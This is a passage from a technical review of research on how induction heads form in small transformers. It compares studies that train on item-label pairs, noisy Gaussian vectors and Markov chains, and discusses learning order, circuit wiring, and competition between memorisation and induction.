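$$\frac{e^{\beta w}}{e^{\beta w} + 2N - 1}.$$

The second head's score is thus $\beta w$, where $w$ measures how well the first head works. With eight pairs and an untrained first head ($\alpha = 0$), $w$ is 1/15. The correct label then gets only 0.115 of the attention even with a strong matching weight of $\beta = 10$, compared with 0.063 by chance. With $\alpha = 5$ and the same $\beta$, it gets 0.998.

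The output weight $\gamma$ grows first. While both heads are untrained, the query receives an average of everything in the context, including the right label, so outputting some of that average already lowers the loss. $\beta$ grows next, because even an untrained first head leaves a faint trace of each item at its label. The previous-token weight $\alpha$ grows last, because a better trace doesn't help until the second head compares it with the query. For long contexts, the paper's equations imply that $\alpha$ initially grows $\beta$ times as fast as $\beta$, so $\alpha$ is about $\beta^2/2$, or only about 0.13 when $\beta$ reaches 0.5.

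*Birth of a Transformer* (2023) found a similar order of learning on another synthetic task. Its model first learned the right outputs while attention was still uniform, and the heads then learned where to attend.

Muşat and colleagues also proved that the time until all three numbers exceed one half grows with the square of the number of pairs. The proof assumes that the query always concerns the last pair, so no later position holds a trace of the same item. The experiments that confirm the result make the same assumption and train only the three numbers. Quadratic growth is therefore well established for the simplified model but remains a conjecture for the full one.

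### Matching noisy vectors

Gonon and colleagues designed a task with no vocabulary. The context is a sequence of random vectors, usually 8 or 16, with independent Gaussian entries. The query is a noisy copy of one of these vectors, chosen at random, and the model must output a fixed linear transformation of the vector that followed the original. In the run they examined most closely, each entry of the query has a correlation of about 0.69 with the corresponding entry of the original. The model can identify the original only by comparing the vectors with the query, which rules out both shortcuts they describe.

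The study uses small versions of GPT-2 and Meta's language model Llama 3, with nine heads per layer. These models are not attention-only, because each layer also has a feed-forward block. In the two-layer Llama version, these blocks hold about three quarters of the weights. The study therefore shows whether the two roles appear in ordinary two-layer transformers, but not how much attention contributes by itself.

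Between steps 120 and 200 of the main run, heads in layer 0 began attending to the previous vector, heads in layer 1 began attending to the vector after the match, and the loss dropped sharply. The timing depends partly on the training schedule, because the learning rate rises steadily until step 200. The scores and the loss also change together, so the curves alone can't show that the heads caused the drop.

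At the end of training, the patterns are clear even when averaged over all nine heads in each layer, so most heads in a layer probably play the same role. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* found similar duplicate heads when the loss ignored predictions on random tokens. The loss here also ignores everything except the final answer.

The researchers then varied the depth from 2 to 32 layers and raised the context length and vector size to as much as 1,024. They also varied the correlation strength, learning rate and batch size. The drop came later and was more gradual on harder tasks, and some training settings prevented learning altogether. But every model that solved the task had high scores for both roles, and no one-layer model solved it.

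These are the widest robustness tests of the two roles, but they give less evidence about the connection between them. The sweeps report only the best head of each kind, and Gonon and colleagues inferred the connection from the attention patterns, the order of the layers and the failure of one-layer models. By their formula, an untrained head already has a previous-token score of about 0.34 with eight vectors, so only scores close to 1 are informative.

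The researchers also tested whether the heads had learned something general. They froze a trained Llama model, gave it new input and output embeddings, and trained only those on the image-label task that Singh and colleagues had used. The model reached 90% accuracy on unfamiliar characters with at most a third of the computation that the same architecture needed when trained from scratch. The frozen heads could evidently match image vectors as well as Gaussian ones. A frozen network with random weights would have been a useful control, because the new embeddings may account for part of the result.

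The theoretical part of the study does use an attention-only model, but it builds in a perfect previous-token head and trains only the second head's QK matrix. If training drives the loss to zero and some technical conditions hold, this matrix keeps growing, and its direction approaches the one that gives the largest margin between the correct match and the nearest mismatch in the training sequences. The eigenvalues of a token-matching matrix don't measure this margin. The growth is logarithmic, so the matrix would only double in size between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000. In some runs, its direction still had a cosine similarity of only 0.8 to 0.95 with the predicted one when training ended.

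### Averaging over all earlier matches

In both of these tasks, the query has one match and one right answer. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, used Markov chains, random sequences in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. There are ten states, and a table of transition probabilities generates each sequence. If the table is unfamiliar, the best a model can do is count what followed the current state earlier:

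$$\hat P(B \text{ follows } A) = \frac{m_{AB} + 1}{n_A + 10},$$

where $n_A$ is the number of earlier transitions out of A and $m_{AB}$ is how many of them led to B. The added 1 and 10 stop the model from being too sure after a few examples. If A has led to B three times and to C once, the formula gives B a probability of 4/14 and C 2/14.

A transformer can do this with what the researchers call a statistical induction head. The first layer attends to the previous state, as usual. The second attends about equally to every position that follows an earlier A and averages the states there, which in this example gives three parts B to one part C. Any head that matches only the current token will average over its matches, so this isn't a new mechanism, although the induction head in the open two-layer language model gives more weight to recent matches.

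Averages cause a problem for an attention-only model because it must add them directly to the logits. If B has followed A three times as often as C has, a head that copies with a strength of 4 raises B's logit by 3 and C's by 1, which makes the odds about 7.4 to 1 instead of 3 to 1. A strength of 2.2 would give the right odds in this case, but a ratio of nine to one would require 2.7. A feed-forward block after the head can correct the odds.

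The model in this study has a feed-forward block and one attention head in each layer, layer normalisation, rotary position embeddings and a width of 64. The 2021 model had no feed-forward blocks and was far wider, with more heads and a much larger vocabulary.

The extra feed-forward blocks changed where the second head gets its inputs. Gibson and colleagues split the network into 23 connections, replaced the signal on each one with its average over 512 sequences, and measured how much the predictions changed. According to the 2021 account, the second head's queries should come from the embedding of the current state and its keys from the first head. In the trained model, both came mainly from the first feed-forward block, which combines each state with the one before it. The second head also copied that block's output rather than the original embedding.

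The attention pattern is still that of an induction head, so the model matches states as expected, but by another route. A composition score computed from the two heads' weights would not detect this route because a nonlinear block lies between the heads. The researchers traced the circuit in a single trained model, and they regard the two routes as equally capable of matching states.

They also built an attention-only version with very few parameters, which allows a closer comparison with the 2021 paper. Its second head could compare the two states directly, or use the first head's output in the query, the key, or both. These options correspond to the four kinds of term in the original expansion of an attention score. All four terms started at zero, and only the K-composition term, which uses the first head's output in the key, grew. The model had no positions to copy because its relative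 position signals never enter the residual stream. Even so, the result shows that training selects the original wiring from the alternatives that remain without a feed-forward block.

### When no induction head forms

Tom Lieberum commented on the speculation in the 2022 sequel about how much context a model needs to form induction heads. He had found that models easily learn induction on a synthetic data set with a context of just four tokens. He thought the context needed generally depends on how useful induction is for the data set's task, rather than on the model.

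He gave no details of the task, and with so few tokens the details matter. If the sequences all had the form A B A B, a head that copied the token before the final A would be right every time without matching anything. Varying the position of the repeated token would prevent this.

The Markov-chain study supports his broader view. Gibson and colleagues trained the same architecture on different numbers of transition tables, fixing the number before each run. With fewer than about 94 tables, the transformer memorised them, so it identified which table had produced a sequence and recalled that table's probabilities, and no induction head formed. With more tables, an induction head appeared abruptly.

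Near the threshold, the outcome depended on the random seed. The researchers trained 64 models with different seeds on 94 tables. Some developed an induction head quickly, while others still had none after 50,000 steps. This difference between seeds is much larger than any reported in studies of language models, but it occurs only where the two solutions are closely matched.

The researchers explain the threshold as competition between solutions, where the first to start predicting well gets the rest of the training signal. To test this, they slowed the learning of previous-state attention without changing what the model could represent, and the threshold roughly doubled. When they included the identity of the current table in the model's input, which makes memorising easier, the threshold rose about tenfold.

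The induction circuit may not last once it forms. With between 94 and an estimated 7,000 tables, the model first learned induction and later replaced it with memorisation, which gives a lower loss on familiar tables. A researcher who looked only at the final weights could wrongly conclude that the circuit had never formed.

In models that had memorised the tables using pairs of neighbouring states, the first layer still attended to the previous state, but the second layer spread its attention across the whole sequence. A strong previous-token head in the first layer is therefore not evidence of an induction circuit by itself.

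### What varies from task to task

| Study | Layers contain | Heads per layer | Position signal | Evidence for the wiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muşat and colleagues | attention only | 1 | added to the stream | the weights themselves |
| Gonon and colleagues | attention and feed-forward blocks | 9 | added to the stream (GPT-2) or rotary (Llama 3) | attention patterns and the order of the layers |
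| Gibson and colleagues | attention and feed-forward blocks | 1 | rotary | removal of each connection in turn |

In all three studies, the models that solved the task by induction had previous-token attention in an earlier layer and attention to the item after a match in a later one. The studies differ more in how the second head receives its information. The wiring was simplest when the first layer contained only one attention head. When that layer had a feed-forward block, the second head read and copied a rewritten version of each state. Singh and colleagues' model had no such block but had eight heads per layer, and its copying relied on the layer 0 heads that weren't previous-token heads. Redwood's language model also used rewritten tokens in its queries. Extra components in the first layer seem to be enough to complicate the circuit, whether or not the data are synthetic.

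The order of learning depends on the data. In the item-label model, previous-token attention comes last because it doesn't improve predictions until the second head can use it. In Hoogland and colleagues' language model, previous-token heads formed before the induction heads. The Markov-chain study suggests that this can happen when attending to the previous token improves predictions even without a second head. Averaged over that study's random tables, the next state is slightly more likely than chance to be the one before the current state, so copying the previous state helps a little, and previous-token attention grows steadily from the start. When Gibson and colleagues removed this correlation by redrawing the second-to-last state of each sequence, previous-token attention grew in proportion to the square of training time. The item-label equations imply the same growth, since $\beta$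 grows steadily and $\alpha$ is close to $\beta^2/2$. In ordinary text, attending to the previous token helps prediction much more, since many common phrases are longer than two tokens.

Both theories predict that longer contexts delay the circuit, but by very different amounts. Quadrupling the number of item-label pairs should make learning take about 16 times as long. For Markov chains, the predicted time grows as $N/\log N$ when the loss counts only the last prediction, so going from 256 states to 1,024 should make learning take about 3.2 times as long. Simulations of the simplified Markov model and of a fuller transformer without its first feed-forward block agree with this prediction. It holds for plain gradient descent with relative position signals, but does not fully describe models that use rotary embeddings or the optimiser AdamW, and the main Markov-chain model uses both.
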